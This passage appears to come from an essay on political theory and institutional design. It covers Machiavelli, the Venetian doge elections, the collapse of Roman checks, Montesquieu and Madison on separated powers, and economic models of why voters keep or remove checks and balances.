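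Machiavelli also thought conflict needed a legal outlet. During a famine, the nobleman Coriolanus urged the Senate to withhold grain so that the commons would give up their new powers. A crowd would have killed him as he left the Senate House if the tribunes had not summoned him to answer a formal charge.

Machiavelli then asks which class should guard liberty. He reasons that the commons have less to gain by destroying freedom, since they mostly want to avoid domination while the nobles want to dominate. But he admits that Sparta and Venice, which gave the nobles this role, stayed free for longer, and that the Roman tribunes kept demanding more offices and eventually backed strong men against the nobility. His case for Rome ultimately rests on empire, because Rome needed a large, armed population to expand, and such a population was hard to control. A republic content with its existing territory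 could copy Venice, as long as necessity never forced it to grow.

His evidence is also weaker than it looks. He ends the three hundred peaceful years with the Gracchi because, by his own account, the same conflict then destroyed Rome's freedom. At most, those years show that a republic can survive class conflict for a long time while both sides prefer a bargain to a fight.

### Electing a doge

Admirers of Venice described it as a mixed constitution that combined rule by one (the doge), by the few (the Senate) and by the many (the Great Council). But the Great Council was made up of nobles, and the main struggle over the dogeship was between old and new noble houses. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the Venetians chose each doge by a ten-round procedure, which Molinari (2019) describes in full in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*. They first drew lots to choose 30 men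 from the council, then nine of those 30. The nine elected a committee of 40, which was cut to 12 by lot, and elections and lots continued to alternate until a college of 41 voted for the doge.

| Who voted | Whom they elected | Approvals needed | Votes that could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, drawn from 30 | 40 | 7 | 3 |
| 12, drawn from the 40 | 25 | 9 | 4 |
| 9, drawn from the 25 | 45 | 7 | 3 |
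| 11, drawn from the 45 | 41 | 9 | 3 |
| All 41 | The doge | 25 | 17 |

Suppose the council has 480 members, 320 in one faction and 160 in the other. In an ordinary majority vote, the smaller faction always loses. Under the Venetian rules, the first committee to vote has nine members, and a faction needs seven of them to control it. If we ignore the rule against two members of one family sitting together, the larger faction gets seven or more seats in about 37% of draws and the smaller in just under 1%. In the other 62%, neither faction can elect anyone without votes from the other, so they have to bargain.

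How much the smaller faction gains depends on how the bargaining goes. Molinari assumes that when neither side controls a committee, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the seats. Under that assumption, if the first nine chose the doge directly, the smaller faction would win about 27% of the time rather than never, though still less than its one-third share of the council. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculate that repeating the lots and votes raises a minority's chances further, though each extra pair of rounds adds less than the one before.

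The lots also made bribery difficult, because nobody knew in advance who would vote. The Venetians also shut the electors in a wing of the palace with boarded windows, barred nominees' relatives from voting, and made campaigning a crime against the state. Manoeuvring continued anyway. In 1423 Francesco Foscari went from 17 approvals in one ballot to 26 in the next and won. His supporters had allegedly voted for a candidate nobody wanted, drawn others to Foscari as the alternative, and then switched to him themselves.

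The procedure lasted for more than five hundred years, but it was not the only reason Venice was stable. Strict laws limited what a doge could do, which made the office less worth seizing. The rules also depended on some willingness to bargain. Molinari contrasts Venice with Genoa, a similar maritime republic, where rigid clans hindered cooperation and the city repeatedly called in outside powers to keep order.

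The procedure also did not protect commoners from nobles. A popular assembly elected the doge until 1172, when the choice passed to electors whom the Great Council appointed. Mowbray and Gollmann found that 70 of the 75 doges elected under the 1268 rules came from families that already sat on the council in 1297.

### How the Roman balance failed

Rome's checks began to fail in 133 BC, while Polybius was still alive. The tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to redistribute public land that rich men had occupied beyond the legal limit. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill, and Gracchus had the assembly vote him out of office. Polybius had written that tribunes must always do what the people decree, a principle that supported Gracchus. But if the people could remove any tribune who opposed them, the veto protected nobody from a popular majority. When Gracchus then sought a second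 term, a group of senators and their followers beat him to death. His brother Gaius died in similar violence twelve years later.

After this, control of the armies mattered more than any vote. In Polybius's account, the Senate could restrain a commander because it supplied his soldiers with grain, clothing and pay. Most soldiers also owned some property, and the poorest citizens, Polybius says, served only in the fleet. In 107 BC the consul Gaius Marius enlisted volunteers who owned nothing. Historians disagree about how sharp a break this was, but over the following decades more and more soldiers had no farm to return to and relied on their general to get them land. When the assembly transferred Sulla's eastern command to Marius in 88 BC, Sulla led his legions into Rome. Julius Caesar paid for some of his legions in Gaul himself, and in 49 BC he invaded Italy when the Senate ordered him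 to give up his command.

The Senate kept its legal power over supplies and commands, but this power stopped restraining generals because they had other ways to reward their troops and no longer feared what the Senate might withhold. Augustus, who won the last of the civil wars, kept every part of the mixed constitution, including the consuls, the Senate and the assemblies. He also took a tribune's powers for himself and commanded most of the legions.

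Walbank calls the resemblance between Polybius's forecast and these events superficial. Polybius did expect popular anger to end in disorder, and his cycle leads from disorder to a new master. But he took the idea of the master from Greek theory, and in his forecast for Rome he blamed the populace and the politicians who flatter it, not generals with private armies.

### Bodin and Hobbes

The French jurist Jean Bodin thought a mixed constitution was impossible. In *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), he defined sovereignty by the power to make law for everyone without needing anyone's consent. Two bodies cannot both have that power. If one must obey the other's laws, it is not sovereign, and if neither must obey, there is no settled law. Bodin therefore classed Rome as a democracy, because the people had the final word on legislation.

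Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War, wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that mixed government "is not government, but division of the Common-wealth into three Factions". According to Lane, he thought a mixed constitution was likely to cause the civil war it was meant to prevent.

Hobbes and other critics of divided power were right that a state needs some way to settle disputes, but it does not follow that a single body must settle them. Two bodies can share the power to make law by requiring each other's agreement, with the old law standing until they agree. The parts of Rome's government settled most of their disputes by bargaining for centuries, which should have been impossible if divided power were no government at all. Hobbes has a better case about the Republic's last century, when neither side would accept defeat and only force could decide between them. But his remedy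 is a sovereign whom nobody can check, and Plato thought no one could be trusted with that position.

### From classes to offices

Historians have also doubted that Rome ever had the balance Polybius described. He treated the people as a single force, and what survives of his account ignores voting systems that favoured the wealthy. Modern scholars disagree about how to classify Rome's constitution. Andrew Lintott and Fergus Millar saw a case for calling Rome a democracy, while Bernard Manin denied that it was one. Claude Nicolet argued that Polybius himself saw it as an aristocracy, partly because he elsewhere calls Rome an aristocratic state. Walbank answered that Polybius made that remark in passing, for rhetorical contrast, and that it cannot outweigh the argument of Book VI.

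That answers Nicolet on what Polybius believed, but not the doubt about Rome itself. Legal powers restrain a ruling class only if people outside it hold some of them. The consuls and the Senate had different powers, but members of the same class filled both, so the one and the few were much less separate in Rome than in Polybius's scheme.

John Adams, who later became the second US president, thought the ancients had not gone far enough. He believed the three orders could balance only if each was "independent and absolute" in its own department, with a veto to defend itself. This arrangement still depended on a country having distinct orders. Britain had a king and hereditary lords, but the new United States had neither, and its founders would not create a nobility. If the same citizens were to supply every branch of government, the branches had to differ in some other way. Montesquieu had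 already provided one by distinguishing legislative, executive and judicial power.

Venice had shown that divided procedures could restrain factions within a single class. But a balance of offices lacks the built-in motive for defending institutions that a balance of classes has. A noble defends the powers of a noble council, however well or badly it is designed, because they protect his family's rank and property. An elected official's power ends with the office, so the designer has to supply another motive for defending it.

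## Separated powers and the means to resist

The American founders combined two devices that people often confuse to make elected officials resist one another. The separation of powers keeps the branches apart, while checks and balances give each branch a limited part in the others' work. A rule that no judge may sit in the legislature is an example of separation. A president's veto is a check, and it breaches strict separation because it gives the executive a part in lawmaking.

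Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, distinguishes both the separation of powers and checks and balances from the division of power, the principle that nobody should have too much power of any kind. Two governors who each made, enforced and judged the law in half a country would divide power without separating it.

### Why each pairing is dangerous

In Book XI, chapter 6 of *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu warns against letting one person or body hold more than one of the legislative, executive and judicial powers. Lawmakers who also execute the laws may pass tyrannical ones in order to execute them tyrannically. Lawmakers who also judge can decide a citizen's case however they like, and an executive that also judges can use the courts to oppress people. He writes that there would be "an end of everything" if one person or body held all three powers.

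Waldron considers these arguments mostly tautologies, since they assert that joined powers are dangerous without explaining what separation adds. Part of his own explanation is that separation makes a government act against people in stages. For example, ministers who hold every power can ruin a newspaper owner by seizing the presses. When powers are separate, the legislature must first pass a general rule, which will also bind the newspapers its members like. The executive must then decide to enforce the rule against this owner, and a court must decide whether the owner broke it. Somebody new can refuse at each stage, and the owner has time to comply or prepare a defence.

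Montesquieu did not want the three powers completely isolated. He gave the king a veto, because otherwise the legislature would soon strip the executive of its powers. The legislature had two chambers, one for the nobles and one for the people's representatives, and each could reject the other's bills. It could also examine how the executive had carried out the laws and impeach the king's advisers, though not the king. The courts had no check on the other powers. Vile (1998) explains in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* that Montesquieu imagined them as temporary juries that applied clear laws and represented no social class. The king, nobles and people did represent real social forces, so his scheme still relied on their motives for checking one another, as the mixed constitution did.

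### Six separations

In *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein breaks the doctrine into six rules and defends each separately.

| Rule | Main reason | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature may not execute | A second body must agree before the state prosecutes anyone | A corrupt executive may refuse to enforce good laws |
| The legislature may not judge | Electoral pressure would distort trials, and lawmakers would rarely strike down their own laws | Judges may have political agendas |
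| The executive may not legislate | It needs permission before it can act against citizens | The legislature may be deadlocked in a crisis |
| The executive may not judge | It would rule on the legality of its own acts | US agencies already decide many cases, under court supervision |
| The courts may not legislate | Judges lack accountability to voters and the knowledge that lawmaking requires | Judges make some law by deciding cases |
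| The courts may not execute | Judges lack the same accountability and knowledge | None that Sunstein thinks has much force |

The list is old, since the Massachusetts constitution already contained all six prohibitions when Madison quoted it in 1788. Sunstein adds that each rule rests on a judgement about how institutions are likely to behave, which may be wrong in some times and places. He suggests that the ban on executive lawmaking may matter most, and warns of Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which transferred legislative power to Hitler's government. The following year the jurist Carl Schmitt defended Hitler's murder of his rivals as an act of true judging. The example shows how dangerous joined powers can be. It also shows that the ban can fail when the legislature gives its power away, as the German parliament did when it passed the Enabling Act under intimidation.

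Sunstein says his six rules have nothing to do with checks and balances, which the US Constitution adds to them. Gargarella (2026), reviewing Sunstein's later book *Separation of Powers*, objects that the book mentions checks only in passing, although the founders' main innovation was to replace strict separation with partial overlap and mutual control. The objection is serious for anyone who distrusts rulers, because a rule against executive lawmaking does not by itself give anyone the power to stop it.

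### Parchment barriers

Opponents of the proposed US Constitution complained that it mixed legislative, executive and judicial power. Madison, in *The Federalist 47* (1788), agreed that gathering all three in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny". But he argued that Montesquieu had objected only to giving the whole of one power to people who held the whole of another. The British constitution, which Montesquieu admired, let the king veto laws and let the House of Lords hear appeals. No American state kept the powers completely apart either, even where its constitution required it.

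This is a fair reading of Montesquieu but a weak rule. A legislature that controlled nine-tenths of the executive's work would not violate it. Madison partly corrects this in *The Federalist 48*, where he adds that no branch should have an overruling influence over another. To prevent such influence, most of the states had relied on written definitions of each branch's powers, which he calls "parchment barriers".

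Virginia's constitution forbade any branch to exercise another's powers, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the assembly had decided cases that belonged to the courts and regularly directed the executive while in session. Judges and executive officials depended on the assembly for their pay, and some for their jobs, so they were unlikely to resist. If they did, the assembly could turn its decision into a law that bound them. Voters had chosen the assembly, but Jefferson thought its 173 members could still be as oppressive as a single despot.

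In Pennsylvania, an elected council of censors reviewed the government's conduct in 1783 and 1784. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated the right to jury trial, changed judges' salaries and decided cases that belonged to the courts. In *Federalist* 50 (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Selections from the Federalist*), Madison says he never heard of the council's decisions changing the legislature's practice.

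Madison chose both examples, and Jefferson had personal reasons to resent the Virginia assembly. The Pennsylvania evidence is stronger, because both sides of a divided council accepted most of the facts. But the council also found frequent breaches by the executive, which Madison attributes mainly to the war and the legislature's wishes. His evidence therefore supports the claim that written limits fail better than it supports his claim that legislatures are the main danger in a republic. Vile, in *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, similarly concludes from a longer history that separation on its own has never been an adequate basis for stable government.

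### Means and motives

Madison's remedy in *The Federalist 51* is to give the members of each branch the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are legal powers, such as a veto. The motive comes from tying officials' interests to the powers of their offices. A senator who lets the president ignore the Senate loses influence too, so an ambitious senator has a reason to object.

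Officials need both the means and the motive to resist encroachment by another branch. A judge may resent the legislature for repeatedly taking over cases but have no power to stop it. A governor with a veto may be afraid to use it if the legislature sets the governor's salary every year. Madison therefore wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the others for their appointment and pay. He made an exception for the appointment of judges because they need special qualifications and because, he argued, permanent tenure would soon end their sense of dependence on whoever chose them.

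Bruff notes in *The Federalist Papers* that older theories relied on competing social classes, while Madison relied on the private ambitions of officeholders. Madison's approach works only if officials care more about their own branch than about their allies in another. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that political parties undermine this assumption, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*.

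Madison thought the branches could not have equal power to defend themselves. The legislature would be strongest in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers. The executive would be weaker and needed a veto, but he doubted that the veto should be absolute, because a president might not dare to use it in ordinary disputes and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. He also thought that voters were the main control on government, and that these devices were only "auxiliary precautions".

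### The instruments

The main American checks work as follows. Encyclopedia.com's *Separation of Powers* lists most of them.

| Instrument | Who acts | What it blocks | How the other side can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The president | A bill that both chambers have passed | Two-thirds of each chamber can override it |
| Control of money | Congress | Spending it has not approved | The president can veto budgets, bargain, or stretch the terms of earlier grants |
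| Confirmation | A majority of the Senate | The president's choice of judges and senior officials | The president can nominate someone else or use acting officials for a time |
| Impeachment | A majority of the House accuses and two-thirds of the Senate convicts | An official's stay in office | The accused can keep the support of just over a third of senators |
| Judicial review | The courts | Laws and executive acts that breach the constitution | Congress can rewrite the law or propose an amendment; presidents can appoint different judges as seats fall vacant |
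| Two chambers | The House or the Senate | A bill that the other chamber wants | The other chamber can offer a compromise |
| Federalism | The states | Federal plans that need state officers | Congress can pay for federal officers or attach conditions to grants |

The required majorities determine how strong these checks are. If every member votes, 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives can sustain a veto. Hamilton wrote that the veto would let presidents defend their office and stop bad laws that Congress had passed in haste.

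Judicial review gives courts much more power than Montesquieu's juries had. Hamilton argued that courts should keep the legislature within its limits. Sunstein adds that legislators who have just voted for a law are unlikely to decide that it is unconstitutional, so a body that did not vote for it should be more impartial. But courts command no soldiers and raise no taxes, so they need other officials to carry out their orders.

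Madison thought federalism gave citizens "a double security". Citizens first divide power between the states and the federal government, and each government then divides its share among its own branches. A state can therefore resist the federal government with its own officials and revenue.

Most of these checks work best against someone who needs others' consent to act. A bill fails if one chamber rejects it, and a judicial nominee does not take office if the Senate does nothing. The checks are much less reliable against a president who acts first, because opponents then have to organise a majority to undo the action.

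### Following one abuse through the system

Suppose a president asks Congress for $2 billion to build detention camps for protesters. The House agrees and 51 senators refuse. The vote should end the plan, but the president orders the defence department to build the camps with money that Congress granted for repairing barracks.

Officials in the department have the next chance to stop it. They can refuse to release the money or sign the contracts, and they have a personal reason to refuse: US law makes it a crime for officials to knowingly and wilfully spend more than Congress has granted. The president can dismiss the department's political leaders. The Senate can reject their permanent replacements, but acting officials may stay long enough to sign the contracts.

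Someone harmed by the plan, such as a farmer whose land the government takes for a camp, can sue. The farmer's lawyers would cite *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Sunstein reads the case to mean that the executive generally needs a "permission slip" from the legislature. The president's lawyers would reply that Congress already gave permission in the law on military spending. A judge can halt construction while the courts decide, but otherwise the camps may be finished before the final ruling.

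Congress can also pass a law that forbids the transfer, but the president can veto it. The president originally needed a majority in each chamber to get the money, but opponents now need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto, so 34 senators can protect a project that 51 refused to fund. Congress has more leverage in the next budget, because either chamber can refuse to fund something else the president wants, and a veto cannot force it to provide the money. But this refusal may close services that voters need, and the president may divert money again.

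States can refuse to lend police or guards to the camps, which raises their cost and delays their opening. The House can impeach the president by a majority vote, but the Senate needs 67 votes to convict if every senator takes part.

The number of checks on a president matters less than whether different people, with different reasons to resist, control them. If there were five chances to stop an abuse, and each failed half the time independently of the others, the president would succeed on average only once in 32 attempts. In practice, checks tend to fail together. The same 34 loyal senators could sustain a veto and block the president's conviction in an impeachment trial, and a president whose party has long controlled the Senate may have appointed many of the judges.

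### Who is to blame?

Some opponents of the Constitution thought that complicated government protected bad rulers. Samuel Bryan, in *Centinel I* (1787), argued that most people never follow politics steadily, so if several bodies share power, some voters will blame the Senate for an abuse, others will blame the House, and they may fail to punish anyone. He proposed giving all lawmaking to one elected chamber, so that voters with a grievance would know whom to remove. Its members would serve short terms and leave by rotation, and delays would prevent hasty laws. The executive and the courts would be separate.

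Bryan's model was Pennsylvania, where voters elected a single legislative chamber every year. Madison's strongest answer is the list of times that chamber violated the state constitution despite those annual elections. Bryan's remark about inattentive voters also weakens his proposal. People who rarely follow politics may miss an abuse even when only one body could have committed it, and some may approve of it.

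Bryan also doubted that selfish officials would produce good government by obstructing one another. Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Criticism of Checks and Balances* notes that he wrote four months before *Federalist* 51, so he was not answering Madison. He was criticizing John Adams, whose three balanced orders he thought could not stay equal for a day. Madison's scheme does not require equal orders, but Bryan's doubt still partly applies to it, because rival ambitions can stop an abuse without producing good policy.

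A later essay, *Centinel, Revived, XXVII* (1789), objects more specifically that the Senate helps to appoint the principal officers and then judges them if the House impeaches them, so senators may protect people they approved. If the House impeached the defence secretary over the camps, many of the senators at the trial might have voted to confirm that secretary. Madison's argument that the branches may share some of each other's work does not resolve this problem, because the sharing itself creates the conflict of interest.

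### Parliamentary government

Parliamentary systems make it easier to know who is responsible when policies fail, because a government with a majority cannot easily blame another branch. Voters elect a parliament, and its majority supports a prime minister and cabinet, who usually sit in parliament themselves. In 1867 the English writer Walter Bagehot called this near-complete fusion of executive and legislature the secret of how English government worked.

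Parliament can remove the government through a confidence vote, usually by a simple majority and without proving any offence. In Germany, parliament must elect a new chancellor in the same vote, which stops parties that agree on nothing else from uniting just to bring down a government.

A prime minister who spent money that parliament had refused could therefore lose office within days, while 34 senators can keep an American president in power until the term ends. But prime ministers seldom need to defy parliament, because they lead its majority. If that majority wants the detention camps, it will vote for the money, so a leader whom the legislature supports is harder to stop in a parliamentary system than in a presidential one.

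Montesquieu warned that liberty would end if a country without a monarch gave executive power to people drawn from the legislature. Vile reads this as a comment on the cabinet government then developing in England. As a general prediction it was wrong, since many parliamentary democracies have remained free. They mostly let the same people serve in the legislature and the executive, but keep courts that neither branch controls.

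### Integrity branches

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman favours constrained parliamentarianism, in which courts and other independent bodies limit a government chosen by parliament. Some of these bodies, called integrity branches, are meant to keep elections and public spending honest, since courts cannot count votes or audit every ministry. An electoral commission may run elections and draw district boundaries, which a governing party could use to stay in power. An auditor checks where public money went, and might discover, before anyone had grounds to sue, that money for barracks had been spent on camps.

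Integrity branches do not vote on policy, so they can restrain dishonest governments without adding another veto for honest ones to overcome. But they need the means and motives to resist the government, which can appoint a friendly auditor, cut the auditor's budget or ignore the auditor's report. Common protections include a long, non-renewable term, a secure salary, and appointment rules that require support from more than one party.

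South Africa, whose parliament elects the president, has an official called the Public Protector who investigates misconduct in government. In 2014 the Public Protector found that President Jacob Zuma had improperly benefited from public money spent on his private home at Nkandla and told him to repay part of it. Zuma did not pay, and parliament, where his party had a majority, adopted a report clearing him. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Public Protector's order was binding and that parliament had acted unlawfully by setting it aside. Zuma then repaid the amount the treasury calculated.

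## When checks reduce abuse, and why parties and voters give them up

Madison called voters the main control on government and treated checks as a supplement. Economists have since worked out how far elections alone can restrain a ruler and when adding a second body helps.

### One ruler and the voters

Acemoglu (2017), in *Introduction to Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, presents the standard calculation, which the economists Robert Barro and John Ferejohn developed. Suppose that one ruler controls a budget of *R* each term. The ruler can take all of it once, after which voters choose someone else, or take a smaller rent *r* every term and win re-election each time. Let *d* be the weight the ruler puts on the next term, so that if *d* is 0.8, a dollar next term is worth 80 cents now. A rent of *r* in every term is then worth

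*r* + *dr* + *d*²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − *d*).

The ruler will settle for this only if it is worth at least *R*. The smallest rent that voters must tolerate is therefore

*r* = (1 − *d*)*R*.

With a budget of 100 and *d* = 0.8, voters have to let the ruler keep 20 a term, and they get 80 in public services. If they let the ruler keep only 10, the ruler would do better to take the whole 100 and leave.

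Voters must tolerate a larger rent from a less patient ruler. At *d* = 0.5 the tolerated rent is 50, and a ruler who expects to lose the next election whatever happens will take everything. A salary reduces the rent, because a ruler who steals the budget also gives up future pay. If the salary is *S*, the tolerated rent falls to (1 − *d*)*R* − *dS*. At *d* = 0.8, a salary of 10 lowers the rent from 20 to 12, and a salary of 25 lowers it to zero.

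All this assumes that voters can see what the ruler takes and can replace the ruler without any burden. In the basic version, the successor is exactly like the ruler they dismiss. If an election burdens voters even slightly, they have no reason to remove a ruler who has stolen from them, and a ruler who understands this has little to fear. The threat of removal becomes believable again if voters learn something about how able a ruler is from the ruler's record and expect a better successor.

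Voters also have less control over a ruler when they don't know what public services cost. Suppose only the ruler knows whether roads were expensive to build this year. If voters demand many roads, the ruler will steal the budget whenever roads are expensive, because meeting the demand is not worth it. If they demand few, they will get few even when roads are cheap.

### Two bodies that must agree

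Adding a second governing body can reduce abuse of power or make it worse. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, find that separating powers prevents abuse only with appropriate checks. The executive and the legislature must have conflicting interests, and policy must require the agreement of both. In a companion working paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), they warn that separation can harm voters if it creates a "common pool" problem, in which several bodies draw on the same money and none bears the full cost of its spending.

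Suppose, as a simplified example, that a president and an assembly can each spend from the same budget of 100 without the other's consent. Each can grab everything except the rent the other already takes. With *d* = 0.8, voters must leave each of them a fifth of what it could grab, or about 16.7. The total is 33.3, compared with 20 for a single ruler, because voters must satisfy both the president and the assembly.

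Now suppose that the president decides how much money to raise, the assembly decides who receives it, and neither can act alone. If they stole the whole 100, the assembly would divide the money after the president had raised it, and might leave the president only 5. Both would then lose office. A president who receives a rent of just over 1 a term values staying in office at more than 5, and so will refuse to take part. Since one refusal stops the theft, voters don't have to allow the assembly a rent as well. The total rent that voters must tolerate falls from 20 to about 1.

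But this works only because the president cannot trust the assembly to share. If the two could rely on each other, the theft would be worth 100 to them jointly, and voters would have to leave them 20 in total, the same as for a single ruler.

Persson and colleagues find that suitable checks also bring out information that officials would otherwise keep to themselves, such as the true cost of public projects. For example, an assembly competing with the president for money has a reason to tell voters that roads cost less than the president claims.

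### How parties restore the trust between branches

Checks are supposed to rest on distrust between the president and the assembly, but members of the same party have reason to trust each other. They expect to work together for years, and they win or lose elections together. Levinson and Pildes make this objection to Madison's design in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), arguing that the United States effectively has two systems of government. When different parties hold the presidency and Congress, the branches compete much as Madison hoped. When one party holds both, members of Congress have more to gain from their president's success than from defending the powers of Congress, and competition between the branches largely disappears.

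One of their remedies is to give powers to the opposition party rather than to the branch as a whole. Germany already does this to some extent, since a quarter of its parliament's members can force an inquiry that the majority does not want.

Streb and Torrens (2009), in *Making Rules Credible*, reach a similar result in a formal model of government borrowing. Before an election, a government is tempted to borrow so that it can cut taxes, spend more and look competent. A rule requires the legislature to approve new debt. A legislature controlled by the government's own party approves the debt because it wants that party to win. An opposition legislature refuses, provided it can make the executive comply with the budget. But divided government has a drawback for voters, because it may force the more competent party to share power with a less competent one.

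Polarization gives voters another reason to tolerate rents. Those who strongly dislike the other party's policies may prefer a corrupt politician who shares their views to an honest opponent. In Forteza and Pereyra's model, from *Separation of Powers with Ideological Parties*, checks always make voters better off when polarization is high and one party is sure to win on policy. With separated powers, voters can remove a corrupt incumbent without giving up the policies they want.

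A laboratory test only partly supported this argument. In *Separation of Powers with Party Polarization. A Lab Experiment*, participants played politicians, who chose how much to take, and voters, who chose whether to re-elect them. Polarization increased both the amount politicians took and their chance of re-election. Adding checks offset the increase in re-election, but the reduction in what politicians took was too small to be statistically significant. The checks also did not make voters respond more strongly to how much politicians took.

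### How many voters punish a breach

In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik measured how much American voters would give up to punish undemocratic conduct. They showed a nationally representative sample of 1,691 voters pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature and asked which they would support. The candidates varied at random in party, policies and personal background. Some also took an undemocratic position, for example that a governor should ignore court rulings by judges from the other party, or should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators would not cooperate.

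Because the positions were assigned at random, Graham and Svolik could compare how similar candidates did with and without an undemocratic position. Candidates who took one lost about 11.7% of the vote share on average. In contests that resembled real ones, where the candidates came from different parties and held the policies typical of those parties, the loss was only about 3.5%, enough to defeat only a candidate who would otherwise have won narrowly. Only about 13.1% of respondents were willing to vote for the other party's candidate when their own party's candidate took an undemocratic position.

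Respondents' choices between imaginary candidates had no real consequences, so Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. The night before Montana's 2017 special election for the House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare these votes with those cast the next day. Gianforte lost support mainly in politically moderate precincts, but still won the seat.

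In the single-ruler calculation, every voter turns against a ruler who takes too much. If only a few do, a politician with a comfortable majority can take much more than 20. The most partisan voters are the least likely to switch, so the threat of being voted out is weakest where one party is safest.

### Why poor voters may vote against checks

Voters sometimes support removing checks, rather than just overlooking an attack on them. Large majorities in Latin America have voted to remove limits on presidents. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) argue that they did so because limits that stop a president from taking rents also make the president cheap to bribe.

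Their model has a poor majority and a rich minority. Voters first decide in a referendum whether to have checks, then elect a president and a legislator. Politicians care about money for themselves and the income of their own group, so poor voters elect a poor president. Everyone then learns whether the rich have managed to organise. If they have, they can offer bribes in return for policies they prefer.

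Without checks, the president taxes at the highest possible rate, keeps some of the money as rents and gives the rest to the poor. The rich cannot profitably bribe this president, who already has the preferred mix of rents and redistribution, because they would have to pay at least as much as they saved. With checks, the legislator would take any rents the president tried to collect, so the president collects none. If the rich stay disorganised, the poor then get all the tax revenue. But a president with no rents will give up a lot of redistribution for a fairly small bribe.

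Suppose that taxes raise 100 and an unchecked president keeps 30, leaving 70 for the poor. With checks, the poor receive 100 if the rich are disorganised. If the rich can pay a bribe, the poor receive nothing in the version where politicians care mostly about money. If the chance of a bribe is 40%, the poor can expect an average of 60 with checks and 70 without, so they are better off removing the checks. They would remove them whenever the chance exceeded 30%.

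Several predictions follow from this model:

- If the rich can never bribe politicians, the poor always keep the checks.
- Higher potential tax revenue can make removal more attractive, because the poor lose more when the rich buy the president. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this may apply to countries with valuable natural resources.
- In a version with a more general description of what politicians want, greater inequality also makes removal more likely.
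- Honest courts protect checks. If courts caught half of all bribes in the example, the chance of a successful bribe would fall to 20%, and the poor would keep the checks.
- The rich can become too good at organising. Once the chance of a bribe passes the threshold, voters remove the checks and the rich end up worse off.

The argument also holds only if the president cares somewhat about the poor. If politicians wanted only money, poor voters would never choose to remove the checks.

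### Three referendums

Voters in three countries approved constitutions that strengthened their presidents:

| Country | Date | Share in favour | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | December 1999 | 72% | A single legislative chamber; more lawmaking power for Hugo Chávez |
| Ecuador | September 2008 | 64% | Rafael Correa could dissolve the legislature once a term and call referendums on almost anything |
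| Bolivia | January 2009 | 61% | Evo Morales no longer needed supermajorities to confirm some of the officials who oversaw government and elections |

In Ecuador, several presidents had won office by promising redistribution and then abandoned it. Correa told voters that banks and the traditional parties still controlled the country, and told Congress that his government was "not for sale". His party ran no candidates for Congress in 2006. After he took office, 82% of voters backed a constitutional convention. His party won 80 of the convention's 130 seats, and the convention dissolved Congress.

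Venezuelans had a similar experience with Carlos Andrés Pérez, who introduced free-market reforms after campaigning on a different programme. Chávez later took control of the courts as well. In 2004 the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and five judges resigned in protest, which let Chávez nominate 17 new ones. In Bolivia, the share of people satisfied with democracy rose from 24% in 2005 to 50% in 2009, so many Bolivians evidently did not think they were giving up democracy.

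These cases support the claim that voters feared a rich elite would capture their presidents, but don't establish that voters thought checks made presidents cheaper to bribe. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that none of the three presidents put it that way. Voters might equally have blamed Congress for blocking reforms, or supported whatever a popular president proposed.

Deadlock alone can turn voters against checks. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra, 2023), participants chose between decision rules with and without checks. They were more likely to weaken the checks when the legislature was blocking a reform, even when the reform would hurt them. Some voters who remove checks may therefore be making a mistake rather than striking the careful bargain that Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

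The model also leaves out much of the risk in that bargain. It has one referendum and one election, and the unchecked president keeps a predictable share. Real voters may find that the president takes more each year and that they can no longer restore the checks. In Venezuela, the electoral authority declared Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, the winner of the 2024 presidential election without publishing detailed results. The opposition published polling-station tallies showing that he had lost heavily.

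### What comparisons between countries can show

If checks reduce abuse, countries with stronger checks should have less of it. Researchers often measure the strength of checks with the Polity database, which scores limits on the executive from 1, for a ruler with unlimited authority, to 7, for one whom a legislature or similar body can match or overrule. Countries with high scores tend to be richer and less corrupt, but checks aren't the only possible explanation. Educated citizens may be better at both defending a legislature and catching corrupt officials. Less corrupt rulers also have less reason to attack the institutions that might expose them.

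In Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik's model, voters keep checks only where the rich have little chance of bribing politicians. If real voters do the same, countries with checks will have less bribery even if the checks do nothing to prevent it.

The scores partly record how rulers behave, so a dictator who chooses restraint can get a similar score to a ruler whom others restrain. Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta and colleagues objected in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that such measures reflect the choices of whoever is in power and change too quickly to capture lasting constitutional limits.

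Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson tried to isolate the effect of institutions in *Unbundling Institutions* (2005) by using death rates among early European settlers in different colonies. Settlers tended to establish governments that protected property where they survived, while colonial powers more often set up institutions to extract wealth where settlers died in large numbers. Those death rates should affect incomes today only through the institutions, and former colonies with stronger limits on government were much richer. But settlers also brought schooling and skills, as Glaeser and colleagues pointed out, so the limits may not explain the whole difference. The study also measured national income, which is only indirect evidence about rents.

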